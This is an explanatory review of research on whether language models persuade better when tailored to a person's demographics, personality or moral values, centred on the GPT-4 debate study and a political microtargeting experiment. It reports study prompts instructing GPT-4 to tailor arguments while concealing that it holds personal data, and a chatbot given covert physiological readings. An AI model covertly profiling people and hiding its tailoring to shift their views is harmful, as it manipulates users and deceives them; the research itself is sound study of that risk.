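# Whether tailoring to personality and moral values makes language models more persuasive

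## What it means to tailor an AI argument to a person

In research on AI persuasion, personalisation means giving a language model information about a person so that it can fit its argument to them. Demographic personalisation uses facts such as age, gender, education, ethnicity and party, while psychological tailoring uses measured or inferred traits, motives or moral values. Either kind of information can be used for microtargeting, which means sending different persuasive messages to different people or small groups. Marketers used microtargeting long before language models existed, and it became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data on about 50 million voters to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election.

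Language models have changed tailoring mainly by making it cheaper. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into estimating someone's psychological profile and writing a message to suit it. Software could already estimate profiles from Facebook likes, posts or card spending, but people still had to write the messages. A language model can now write them too.

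In 2025, Salvi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 argued more persuasively when it had a few demographic facts about its opponent, and suggested that personality traits or moral values would probably strengthen the effect. In tests of this suggestion, "tailoring works" can mean that a message written for someone's own profile is more persuasive than one written for a different profile, that it is more persuasive than a good message written for nobody in particular, or that adding psychological data to demographic data makes messages more persuasive. These claims need different experiments, and any one of them can be true without the others.

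### The data a model can receive

Demographic facts are the easiest to collect. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, an experiment on political messages, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked people for ten attributes: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religious affiliation, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. They based the selection partly on what a campaign could find in a real voter database. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) uses a shorter list, in which people rate their political orientation from far left to far right.

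To tailor an argument to a demographic profile, such as a 58-year-old Republican without a degree, a model has to infer what such a person tends to care about from associations it learned in training. Hackenburg and Margetts point out two ways this can go wrong. The model may misjudge what a narrow group believes, or it may be right about the group's typical view but ignore the variety within it, which produces messages that readers find stereotyped.

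Psychological data are meant to reduce the number of those guesses. The most common source is the Big Five, the standard model of personality, which describes each person by their scores on five scales. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and interest in art. Conscientiousness covers order, persistence and reliability. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. Agreeableness covers compassion, respect and trust, and neuroticism covers anxiety, low mood and volatility. Most people score far from the extremes, so talk of "extraverts" and "introverts" simplifies a continuous measure.

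EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2-Short Form(BFI-2-S)* reproduces a widely used personality questionnaire of 30 statements, along with its scoring. Each statement completes the phrase "I am someone who...", and people mark their agreement from 1 to 5. "Is outgoing, sociable" counts towards extraversion, while "Tends to be quiet" counts against it, so the scorer reverses the answer to the second and a 2 becomes a 4. Each trait score combines six answers. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* also provides full and extra-short forms, though fewer questions generally give a rougher estimate.

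An experiment can count as psychological tailoring even if the model never sees anyone's score. Matz and colleagues had a model write one advertisement for each end of a trait, working from a few adjectives. Participants compared the two advertisements and filled in a 30-item questionnaire, and the researchers checked whether people's scores predicted which advertisement they preferred.

Moral foundations theory supplies a different sort of profile. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004, after reviewing work in anthropology and in evolutionary and cultural psychology, to explain why moral judgements vary so much between cultures while drawing on recognisably similar concerns. Their answer was that people everywhere have access to a small set of moral intuitions, quick and automatic rather than reasoned out, on which each culture builds its own morality. The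 classic list has five:

- care, which is about sparing others physical and emotional harm
- fairness
- loyalty to one's own group
- authority, meaning deference to legitimate leaders and tradition
- purity, meaning the avoidance of bodily and spiritual contamination

Proponents of moral foundations theory call care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues summarise two decades of results showing that liberals in the United States score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on the binding foundations. This pattern is the basis of moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of moral values the audience already holds.

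The same pattern suggests caution about what moral data can add. If moral foundations correlate with ideology, a persuader who knows someone's party already knows part of their moral profile, but only part. Atari and colleagues cite work in which foundation scores predicted people's positions on contested issues over and above ideology, age, gender, religious attendance and interest in politics. But scores that predict someone's position may not predict which argument will change it.

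Critics also objected that the original 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire combined two ideas in its single fairness scale, equal shares for all and reward in proportion to contribution. Its internal consistency, the degree to which answers to items on the same scale agree, was often poor. In one sample of Americans and Indians, it was 0.66 for care and 0.64 for fairness, below the 0.70 that researchers usually want. Atari and colleagues therefore developed a second version with data from 25 populations. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality, making six foundations with six statements each. People rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5. For example, "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue" measures care, and "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country" measures loyalty.

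The last kind of data is what a person already thinks about the topic. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate 20 statements on subjects such as education and the cost of living. Each participant then picked four topics on which they had a clear position, and a chatbot argued the other side. Given a person's opinion, and especially the reasons behind it, a model can answer their actual objection without a theory of their personality or group. People usually volunteer this information in conversation anyway, so it is hard to run a chatbot experiment in which the "generic" version has no personal information at all.

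### How researchers measure persuasion

The simplest outcome is perceived persuasiveness, or how convincing people say a message is. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people charity appeals written as social media posts and averaged their agreement, from 1 to 7, with three statements, including "The message in this social media post is convincing". Matz and colleagues mostly asked participants to mark which of two advertisements was more effective, and by how much, on a scale with one advertisement at each end.

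Attitude change is a shift in a person's stated view of an issue. Researchers measure it by asking how much people agree with a statement, either before and after they see the message, or only afterward, comparing their answers with those of a control group that saw no message. The control group matters because opinions drift and people do not answer the same question identically twice. Hackenburg and Margetts asked five questions about the issue after the message and found that GPT-4's non-targeted messages raised support by an average of 6.2 percentage points over the control group.

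"Percentage points" in this literature usually means hundredths of the answer scale, not the share of people who changed their minds. An average shift of 6 points could come from everybody moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way. How an effect converts to percentage points also depends on the scale. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports effects of 0.05 to 0.08 of a scale unit, which it converts to 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

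Some studies count how many people moved at all and report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. Wei and colleagues gave a chatbot live readings of participants' heart rate and pupil size in some conversations but not in others. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings (odds of 25 to 22, or 1.14) and in 12 of 46 without them (odds of 12 to 34, or 0.35). The odds ratio is 1.14 divided by 0.35, or about 3.2. The share of conversations with movement only doubled, from 26% to 53%, so reading "3.2 times the odds" as "3.2 times as many people" greatly overstates the effect. The estimate is also very imprecise because the study had only 24 participants, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

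Odds ratios also need a stated baseline. *Successive Training Stages* cites the result of Salvi and colleagues as an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion over a persuader without personal data. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) give the figure as 81.7% in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, and correctly describe the comparison as one with human debaters. The first description implies that personalisation caused the whole difference, but GPT-4 may simply have been the better debater.

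Persuaders usually want to change people's behaviour, which researchers seldom observe. Caffier and colleagues gave each participant a small but real bonus of ten cents to keep or divide among the charities whose appeals they had read.

These measures do not always change together, and perceived persuasiveness is the most likely to differ from the others. Someone who already agrees with a message may find it very convincing but have little room to change their attitude. A message in a familiar tone can earn a high rating for its style. A two-ended scale can record a preference between two messages even when neither changes anyone's mind. Hackenburg and Margetts found that people who read accurately targeted messages were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of non-targeted ones to say that the message would appeal most to someone somewhat like themselves, yet the targeted messages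 did not shift attitudes further. In the chatbot study by Wei and colleagues, access to sensor readings raised persuasiveness ratings by 1.42 points on a seven-point scale while participants did not know about the sensors, but by only 0.33 after they were told. Attitude change showed no comparable drop. This is weak evidence on its own, because the sample was small and the disclosure always came halfway through the session.

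Personalisation can also affect what people do more than how they rate an appeal. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, people gave 13.7% of their bonus in response to personalised appeals and 11.1% in response to generic ones, but rated the two kinds almost equally (4.93 and 4.94, respectively, among model-written appeals).

People who rate a message highly are often the ones it moves, as defenders of ratings point out, but this does not establish which message works better. Suppose three readers rate message A at 3, 5 and 7 and shift their views by 1, 3 and 5 points, while three others rate message B at 2, 4 and 6 and shift by 2, 4 and 6. Across the six readers, ratings and shifts correlate strongly, at 0.83. Yet message A has the higher average rating (5 against 4), while message B has the larger average effect (4 against 3). Carrella and colleagues acknowledge this objection and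 point to longitudinal experiments in which vaping-prevention advertisements that people rated as more persuasive did later make them less susceptible to vaping. Ratings can therefore provide information about real effects, but researchers have to establish how much for each kind of message.

*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on 317 studies, found that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Ranking messages by how much they change attitudes is therefore a reasonable guide to how they would rank by their effect on behaviour.

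The distinction matters because large claims sometimes rest on ratings alone. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that matching political advertisements to personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. It counts people as persuaded if they answer above the midpoint of a five-point perceived-persuasiveness scale, and the calculation includes no data on their votes or opinions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most experiments use simplified one-off situations, such as rating a single static message, and that most test generic messages, which leaves personalisation understudied.

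### When tailoring pays

Tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same message (effect heterogeneity) and the persuader's data can predict those differences. The following example illustrates this with made-up numbers. Half of a population is type X and half is type Y, and a persuader has two messages. The figures are shifts in attitude, in percentage points.

| | Type X | Type Y | Average if everyone gets it |
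|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Message B | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Matched messages, A for people of type X and B for people of type Y, move people by 9 points on average. Mismatched messages, B for X and A for Y, move them by 6. The best generic message, A, moves them by 8. An experimenter who compares matched with mismatched messages finds a matching effect of 3 points, but a campaign that switches from the best generic message to matched ones gains only 1. That gain comes entirely from type Y, because type X receives A either way. The other 2 points of the matching effect arise because mismatched messages persuade less than the generic one.

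Caffier and colleagues tested matched, mismatched and generic messages. In their first experiment, appeals written for the wrong demographic profile raised less money, while appeals for the right profile had no significant advantage over generic ones. Many experiments leave out the generic message, and the terms they use can make this hard to notice. Carrella and colleagues call one set of advertisements "non-targeted", but their central comparison is between advertisements that match a person's level of openness and those that don't. They also recruited only people from the top or bottom 30% on openness, where a mismatch is largest.

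The best message must also differ between the two types; it is not enough that they respond differently. If message B moved X by 8 points and Y by 4, their responses would still differ, but A would be the better message for both and there would be nothing to tailor. A difference in opinions does not guarantee a difference in the best message. *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (LSE Impact Blog, 2025) reports that individually targeted climate messages were not uniquely powerful, even though climate policy seems well suited to targeting because groups in society want different policies.

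Researchers who study microtargeting disagree mainly about how much people's responses to messages differ in ways a persuader could use. Political scientists have mostly found little usable difference. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, summarizes the field as finding that political advertisements have small and uniform effects, and Hackenburg and Margetts likewise cite evidence that political messages sway people in broadly similar ways whatever their demographic traits. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing messages, such as whether to tell a story or whether to present one side or both. The option that was better on average had only a small advantage, and it was not reliably better in a new case, even after the reviewers specified several conditions that might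 determine when it would be. Responses therefore do vary, but in ways that are hard to predict.

In 2022 Ben Tappin and colleagues tested many video advertisements on more than 23,000 people, trained a statistical model to pick the best one for each kind of viewer, and compared its choices with the single best advertisement overall. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, targeting by one attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than using the best single advertisement. The benefit varied greatly between the two policies they tested. Adding more attributes, including moral values, brought no further improvement.

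Errors in profiling eat into whatever gain there is. Suppose that the persuader in the example identifies each person's type correctly with probability *p*, and that mistakes are equally likely for both types. A correct guess delivers a matched message, worth 9 points on average, and a wrong guess a mismatched one, worth 6:

tailored average = 9*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 3*p*

The best generic message gives 8, so the gain from tailoring disappears at *p* = 2/3. Below that accuracy, a persuader would do better to ignore the profile and send everyone message A. If the two types are equally common, a coin toss gets half of them right, so the profile must beat chance by about 17 percentage points for tailoring to break even.

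The same calculation gives the value of psychological data. If demographic facts identify the type 70% of the time, the tailored average is 8.1, barely above the generic message. If a personality or moral questionnaire identifies it 90% of the time, the average is 8.7, which is 0.6 points higher than with demographics. These accuracies, like the other numbers, are illustrative. In practice, a persuader who infers traits from someone's writing or online behaviour will do worse than one with a completed questionnaire, and a questionnaire helps only if the trait it measures affects which argument works.

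### How large an experiment has to be

Effects of this size are hard to detect. For an experiment that compares the averages of two equal groups, the usual formula is

*n* per group = 15.7 × (SD / difference)²

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. The constant is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a true difference while holding the risk of a false alarm to 5%. Because the ratio is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of people. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the comparisons in the example require:

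| Comparison | Difference in points | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Matched and mismatched messages | 3 | about 700 |
| Matched and best generic messages | 1 | about 6,300 |
| Questionnaire and demographic profile | 0.6 | about 17,400 |

Detecting a difference of half a point would take about 25,100 people per group. Comparing tailored messages with mismatched ones is by far the cheapest test to run, but it is also the least informative about what a persuader would gain by tailoring.

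Better designs need fewer people. If researchers measure attitudes beforehand and adjust for them, the required sample shrinks by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the two answers, so a correlation of 0.8 reduces 6,300 people per group to about 2,300. Showing every person several kinds of message also helps. Carrella and colleagues tested whether a warning makes targeted advertisements less persuasive. Their pilot split 565 people into two groups, and they later calculated that it had only a 25% chance of detecting the smallest effect they cared about. In their next three studies, with samples of 432 to 669, each person saw advertisements with and without the warning, which raised that chance above 94%. This design works well for ratings of short advertisements. It is less suited to studying attitude change, because one message may have already persuaded a person before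 they see the next.

Even large experiments can miss a gain as small as the one in the example. Hackenburg and Margetts assigned about 16% of their 8,587 participants (roughly 1,370 people) to read a non-targeted message and 64% (roughly 5,500) to read an accurately targeted one. With a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing groups of that size would reliably detect a difference of about 1.7 points, but would detect a 1-point difference less than half the time.

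## GPT-4 debates with a demographic profile

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate online against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the 600 debates, one side received six facts about the other: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. This design allows a comparison between demographic personalisation and a generic argument from the same model. The experiment included no mismatched profiles and collected no psychological data.

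The study became known for finding that GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human debaters. Whether the facts themselves helped is much less certain, and in September 2026 the researchers withdrew their claim that the facts made a statistically significant difference.

### How the debates worked

The researchers varied whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent had the profile, and whether the topic was one on which people held weak, moderate or strong opinions. This 2 × 2 × 3 design has 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each. Most of the analysis pools the three kinds of topic, which leaves four groups of 150 debates.

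After filling in a survey with the six facts, participants had one minute to rate their agreement with a proposition, such as "Should students have to wear school uniforms?", from 1 to 5. The platform then told them which side to argue, chosen at random regardless of their own view. They had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to answer their opponent's opening and three to write a conclusion. Afterwards they rated their agreement again, guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI, and were told which it was.

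*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier working paper on the first 820 participants, describes the instructions given to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so at most six in a whole debate. In the personalised condition, the prompt listed the six facts and marked political orientation as important. It instructed GPT-4 to use arguments more likely to convince this particular opponent, and never to mention the facts or reveal that it had them.

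Even without the profile, GPT-4's arguments were partly tailored to the person, because from its second turn onwards it was answering what they had said. But many participants were defending a position they did not hold, so their words may have revealed less about them than ordinary conversation would. That could make a profile more useful in this experiment than elsewhere.

### GPT-4 against human debaters

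Salvi and colleagues measured how much people agreed with their opponent's side after the debate, adjusting for how much they agreed beforehand. They estimated how much each kind of opponent, compared with a human given no profile, changed the odds that a person ended above any given point on the five-point scale.

| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval | P value |
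|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without the profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with the profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Only the result for GPT-4 with the profile is statistically significant. Some later papers cite a figure of 81.7%, which comes from the working paper, published before the last 40 debates between humans were finished. Humans with the profile had to read it and work out how to use it within the few minutes they had for writing, so their result is weak evidence of what a person with more time could do.

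In a simpler analysis, people who debated GPT-4 with the profile moved 0.36 points further towards their opponent's position than people who debated a human (interval 0.12 to 0.60), which is 9% of the distance from one end of the scale to the other. Salvi and colleagues consider this analysis less suitable for answers on a five-point scale.

The article's summary also states that GPT-4 with the profile was more persuasive than a human "64.4% of the time" in pairs where the two were not equally persuasive. An increase of 81.2% means an odds ratio of 1.812, and the percentage follows from it:

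1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

Excluding ties makes a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the people who debate a human end up on their opponent's side. Their odds of doing so are 0.5, and multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 0.906 for people who debate GPT-4, so 47.5% of them end up on its side. If one person is picked at random from each group, the chance that only the person who debated GPT-4 is persuaded is 0.475 × 0.667, or 32%. The chance that only the person who debated a human is persuaded is 0.333 × 0.525, or 17%. The other 51% of pairs are ties, in which both people are persuaded or neither is. GPT-4 is more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs that are not tied but in less than a third of all pairs.

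The formula is exact only when there are two possible outcomes, as in this example. On a five-point scale, it gives a slightly high result. If people's answers after debating a human were spread evenly over the five points, the same odds ratio would put GPT-4 ahead in about 62% of untied pairs, and a fifth of pairs would be ties.

GPT-4's style may also have affected the comparison with humans. Participants recognised it as an AI about three times in four, and people who thought they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because the arguments were especially good. When the researchers controlled for these beliefs, GPT-4's advantage over humans when it had the profile fell only from 81.2% to 70.2%, so the beliefs do not explain most of it.

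### GPT-4 with and without the profile

In the table, GPT-4 beat humans by a statistically significant margin with the profile but not without it. This does not establish that the profile made GPT-4 more persuasive, because it does not test the difference between the two versions of GPT-4, whose confidence intervals overlap widely. Dividing one odds ratio by the other compares the versions directly. 1.812 / 1.219 is about 1.49, so the profile raised the odds of greater agreement by an estimated 49%.

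The 2025 article reported that this difference was significant, with a P value of 0.04, the same as in the working paper, and concluded that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The correct estimate is +48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07. The revised article states that this comparison cannot by itself establish that personalisation gives GPT-4 an additional advantage, and advises caution in attributing GPT-4's success against humans to personalisation alone. The 81.2% figure for that success has not changed.

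A P value of 0.07 is only slightly weaker evidence than one of 0.04, and the best estimate is still that the profile helped. The larger problem is that the experiment was too small to rule out either no effect or a doubling of the odds. The width of the corrected interval implies that, with 150 debates in each group, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the profile raised the odds by at least about 84%. If the true increase is 48.7%, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it more often than not. An 80% chance of detecting that increase would take roughly 350 debates per group, and a smaller effect would require more.

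### Strong opinions and hardened ones

When Salvi and colleagues analysed the three kinds of topic separately, GPT-4 with the profile still significantly outperformed humans on topics with weak or moderate opinions. On topics with strong opinions, the estimate was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1% (P = 0.14). The evidence of an effect is weaker for these topics, but each analysis used only a third of the debates, so this is not good evidence that the effect itself is smaller. In the analysis the researchers planned before collecting data, which left out humans with profiles, the result was significant for all three kinds of topic.

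The sorting of the topics by strength of opinion is also questionable. The researchers asked 60 US residents to rate 60 candidate propositions, dropped the 10 that divided people least and the 20 that were hardest to debate, and sorted the remaining 30 by how far the average rater was from neutral. This put the legality of abortion and the death penalty among the topics with weak opinions, and school uniforms among those with strong ones. The working paper reports that the categories correlated very poorly with how strongly the participants themselves felt. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether personal data help to move people with firm views.

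In Salvi and colleagues' working paper, debating moved people away from their opponent's position, on average, in every condition except GPT-4 with the profile. People who debated a human ended 0.22 points further from their opponent's side than they began, while people who debated GPT-4 with the profile ended 0.14 points closer. More than half of the gap between these two groups therefore comes from people moving away from human opponents' positions rather than towards GPT-4's.

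The researchers suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves, because they wrote their own case before reading anyone else's. "Hardening" is also a loose description. Someone who disliked school uniforms, had to defend them and came to like them a little more would count as moving away from their opponent, although their original opinion had softened. No group wrote arguments without facing an opponent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the opponent's arguments from that of writing one's own. This matters less for comparisons between conditions, since everyone had to write, but it makes the experiment weak evidence of how far GPT-4 would move someone who was only reading or chatting.

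### What the profile changed in the arguments

If the profile did make GPT-4 more persuasive, it should have changed what GPT-4 wrote. Salvi and colleagues looked for a difference with software that counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotions and scores a text for qualities such as analytical thinking. They found that GPT-4 wrote in much the same way with the profile as without it. Compared with humans, GPT-4 wrote text that was more analytical, shorter and harder to read, and it used "I" and "you" less, though the instructions to be brief and not to address the opponent explain part of this. Humans told more stories and appealed more to similarity and trust.

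The researchers hypothesize that the profile affected which issues GPT-4 raised and not how it wrote about them. In a debate on school uniforms, for instance, a model might stress discipline to one person and the cost of clothes to another, in sentences of the same length and tone. Software that measures style would barely detect the change. They give an example of a debate in which this could have happened, but did not test the idea across the experiment. They call the process "a very open question".

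Since the correction, a simpler possible explanation is that the arguments looked alike because the profile made little difference. The analysis of style cannot decide between these explanations. Salvi and colleagues have published the debates as a dataset, so someone could help answer the question by recording which issues GPT-4 raised in each debate and checking whether they varied with the opponent's profile.

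### Limits and later evidence

The human debaters were at a disadvantage because they had little time and many had to argue for something they did not believe. When the researchers kept only the debates in which opponents argued for the side they already agreed with, GPT-4 with the profile still outperformed humans by 122.8%, but there were so few of these debates that the interval ran from 6.2% to 367.3%. The human opponents were also paid survey participants rather than skilled persuaders. Later experiments have tested models against skilled persuaders.

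Other limits apply to both versions of GPT-4. The debates were anonymous and followed a fixed format, and everyone knew they were in an experiment. Participants gave their final opinion straight after the debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changes lasted. It also can't show which of the six facts mattered. Political affiliation, which the prompt singled out, could account for any benefit by itself.

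A small experiment with a similar format found no benefit from a profile. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. In one debate, the researchers gave the model each person's age, gender, profession, education, main country of residence and Big Five scores from a ten-item questionnaire. People moved towards the model's position by an average of 0.48 points on a seven-point scale in that debate, compared with 0.78 in a debate without personal data. The share who moved at all was 34.0% with personal data and 42.7% without it. The researchers noticed that much of the text in the personalised replies expressed empathy and restated people's views, which left less room for facts.

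The margin of error on each average is about 0.46 points, so this result does not show that personal data backfired. The study is also not a close replication of the GPT-4 experiment, because people argued for their own opinions and the topics were less partisan. The model received demographic and personality data together, so Timm and colleagues could not tell whether the personality scores helped or hurt.

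*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combines the two GPT-4 conditions with ten other comparisons between models and humans. Overall, models and humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, though results varied a lot between studies. The model had personal data in only one of the 12 comparisons, GPT-4 with the profile, so the meta-analysis cannot show whether its success is typical of personalised models. Outside debates, the evidence is mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts found that personalised messages had no advantage over generic ones, and Caffier and colleagues found an advantage in only one of their two experiments.

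### The suggestion about stronger effects

In their discussion, Salvi and colleagues write that "even stronger effects could probably be obtained" if the model also knew about a person's psychology, including their personality and moral values. They expect the same of stronger prompts, which they suggest developing with the help of prompt engineering, fine-tuning or "specific domain expertise". They tested none of these. They added the psychological attributes after the working paper, where the corresponding passage mentions digital traces, behavioural data, prompt engineering and fine-tuning, but not personality or morality.

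Only the part about psychological attributes concerns knowing more about the person. To test it, an experimenter would have to compare a model given demographic facts and a personality or moral profile with one given the demographic facts alone. Prompt engineering means improving the instructions, which could help a model use personal data or simply argue better. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training, so it is not really a way of writing prompts. The researchers do not say what they mean by domain expertise, which could be knowledge of the topic or experience of persuading people about it. Better prompts, training and expertise could all make generic arguments more persuasive too, so a gain from any of them would not show that personalisation had become more valuable.

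The researchers expected more because GPT-4 had done so well with so few facts and such a simple prompt. The correction weakens this argument, because it is no longer clear that the facts contributed anything. Even if they did, further data might add little, as in Tappin and colleagues' study of video advertisements. But six sentences and a basic instruction gave GPT-4 little opportunity to tailor its arguments, so a null result with this setup would not have ruled out a benefit from a richer profile.

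## GPT-4 political messages written from voter data

Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each reader, compared with six in the debates, and it wrote about 200 words instead of a few sentences. The experiment was also much larger, with 8,587 participants. It included messages written for the wrong profile, so it could test whether matched messages were more persuasive than mismatched ones as well as generic ones. Unlike in the debates, each participant read a single message and could not reply.

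### How the experiment worked

Participants lived in the United States and came from the survey platform Prolific. They reported ten facts about themselves. A web application then randomly assigned them to one of four conditions and, if the condition required it, inserted facts into GPT-4's prompt while they waited.

In the accurate targeting condition, by far the largest, GPT-4 received one, three, five, seven or nine of the person's real attributes, picked at random. In the false targeting condition (10% of participants), it received the same numbers of attributes, but they were wrong. Other participants read a generic message that GPT-4 wrote without any information about them, and a control group (also 10%) read no message. Each message argued for a position on digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. On privacy, GPT-4 had to argue against stronger rights.

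For the targeted messages, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to tailor its arguments, tone and style to the person without revealing that it knew anything about them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?* gives the example of a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a degree and a 61-year-old religious conservative man who finished only high school. In principle, these two voters should receive very different messages about the same policy.

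The false profiles were a check on whether any benefit of targeting came from the fit between message and reader. If mismatched messages had worked just as well, any benefit would have come from something else, such as a more vivid style.

### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

The figures below are percentage-point increases in support over the control group. The P values compare accurate targeting with the generic message. The average gives more weight to issues that the experiment measured more precisely.

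| Issue | Accurate targeting | False targeting | Generic message | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 | 0.171 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 | below 0.001 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 | 0.042 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 | 0.547 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 | 0.226 |

On average, accurately targeted messages were slightly less persuasive than generic ones, though the difference was not significant. They did significantly worse on two issues, with an effect about 40% weaker than the generic message's on China and about a third weaker on NATO. Support for renewable energy was already so high that no kind of message had a detectable effect, so that issue provides little evidence about whether targeting helps.

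Accurate targeting also had no significant advantage over false targeting on average (4.83 against 3.12 points, P = 0.152). The generic message was significantly more persuasive than false targeting, with about twice the effect (P = 0.016).

On NATO, whether targeting appeared to work depended on the comparison. Matched messages beat mismatched ones by 4.66 points, a large and highly significant difference, so an experiment without a generic message would have looked like a clear success for targeting. But a campaign that replaced its generic message with matched ones would have lost 2.75 points.

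The targeted messages did 1.37 points worse on average than the generic message. The P value of 0.226 implies a 95% interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better. This interval is wider than expected from the sample size alone, perhaps because results varied so much between issues, but it still makes a large benefit from this kind of targeting unlikely.

GPT-4 tailored its messages to some extent. Readers of falsely targeted messages were 2.8 points more likely than readers of accurately targeted ones to say that the message would best persuade someone very different from themselves. But most people thought every kind of message would appeal both to people like them and to people unlike them. Readers of accurately targeted messages were also 3 points more likely than readers of generic ones to guess that an AI had written the message.

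### More facts about the reader

Messages based on more facts about the voter were not significantly more persuasive, although they should have been if the profiles had been too thin. Hackenburg and Margetts estimated that each additional attribute raised the effect by 0.13 points, which was not significantly different from zero (P = 0.20). The estimates for single issues ranged from a loss of 0.27 points per attribute on NATO to a gain of 0.37 on China, and none was significant. Messages written from nine attributes also did not differ significantly in effect from messages written from one (P = 0.805).

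Even if the gain of 0.13 points per attribute is real, it is too small to change the overall result. The targeted messages used five attributes on average, so using nine would add about half a point and bring their effect to roughly 5.3 points, still below the generic message's 6.20.

It did not matter much which facts GPT-4 had. Targeting by party was no more effective than targeting by age, religion or any other attribute. But the researchers did not test for combinations of facts that work especially well, so two facts might be useful together even if neither is useful alone.

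The researchers compared the effect of targeting by readers' age, gender, education, party, political engagement and religion. It differed noticeably only by age, with people aged 46 or older changing their views more in response to targeted messages than younger people did. Six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time, so the age difference needs replication.

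### Why the profiles did not help

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The simplest is that the best argument for a policy may depend little on the reader. If one argument for sanctions on China is especially convincing, a model that replaces it with a more personal one will be less persuasive.

The other two are the risks described earlier, that a model may misjudge what a group believes or stereotype its members. The researchers cite an evaluation of nine language models as evidence of misjudgement. None of the models accurately reproduced the range of political opinion in 22 American demographic groups, even when told to answer as a member of the group.

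Stereotyping could be a side effect of training. Developers train models on how people rate the models' replies, and there is evidence that this pushes a model towards the most common view in a group. GPT-4 might then write to every Democrat as if they were a typical one.

The experiment doesn't establish which explanation is right, but the results for additional attributes fit the first better. A model that misjudges or stereotypes narrow groups should do worse as the description gets narrower, and GPT-4 did not. However, the extra facts may have improved the messages in one way while making them more stereotyped in another. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest testing this more directly by checking whether models are better at persuading the groups whose opinions they represent more accurately.

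The generic message's lead may also come partly from its simpler prompt. In the targeted conditions, GPT-4 had to build an argument around someone's attributes while hiding that it knew them, which the generic prompt did not require. Accurate and false targeting used the same instructions, so comparing them isolates the effect of correct information.

The researchers tested one model with one prompt, on a sample that leaned liberal and Democratic. They suggest their findings may be a lower bound on what targeting with language models can do. Better models might well tailor more skilfully, but they might also write better generic messages, so the gap between the two might not grow.

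### The dispute over demographic data

Four months later, Jacob Teeny, who studies marketing at Northwestern University, and Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School responded with a letter, *We Need to Understand "When" Not "If" Generative AI Can Enhance Personalized Persuasion*. Both had worked on the experiments in which ChatGPT wrote advertisements for different personalities. The title reflects an argument Teeny had made before. Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on matching messages to people and noted that most of it had concluded that matching helps. They also described cases in which it backfired, and tried to explain why the results differed.

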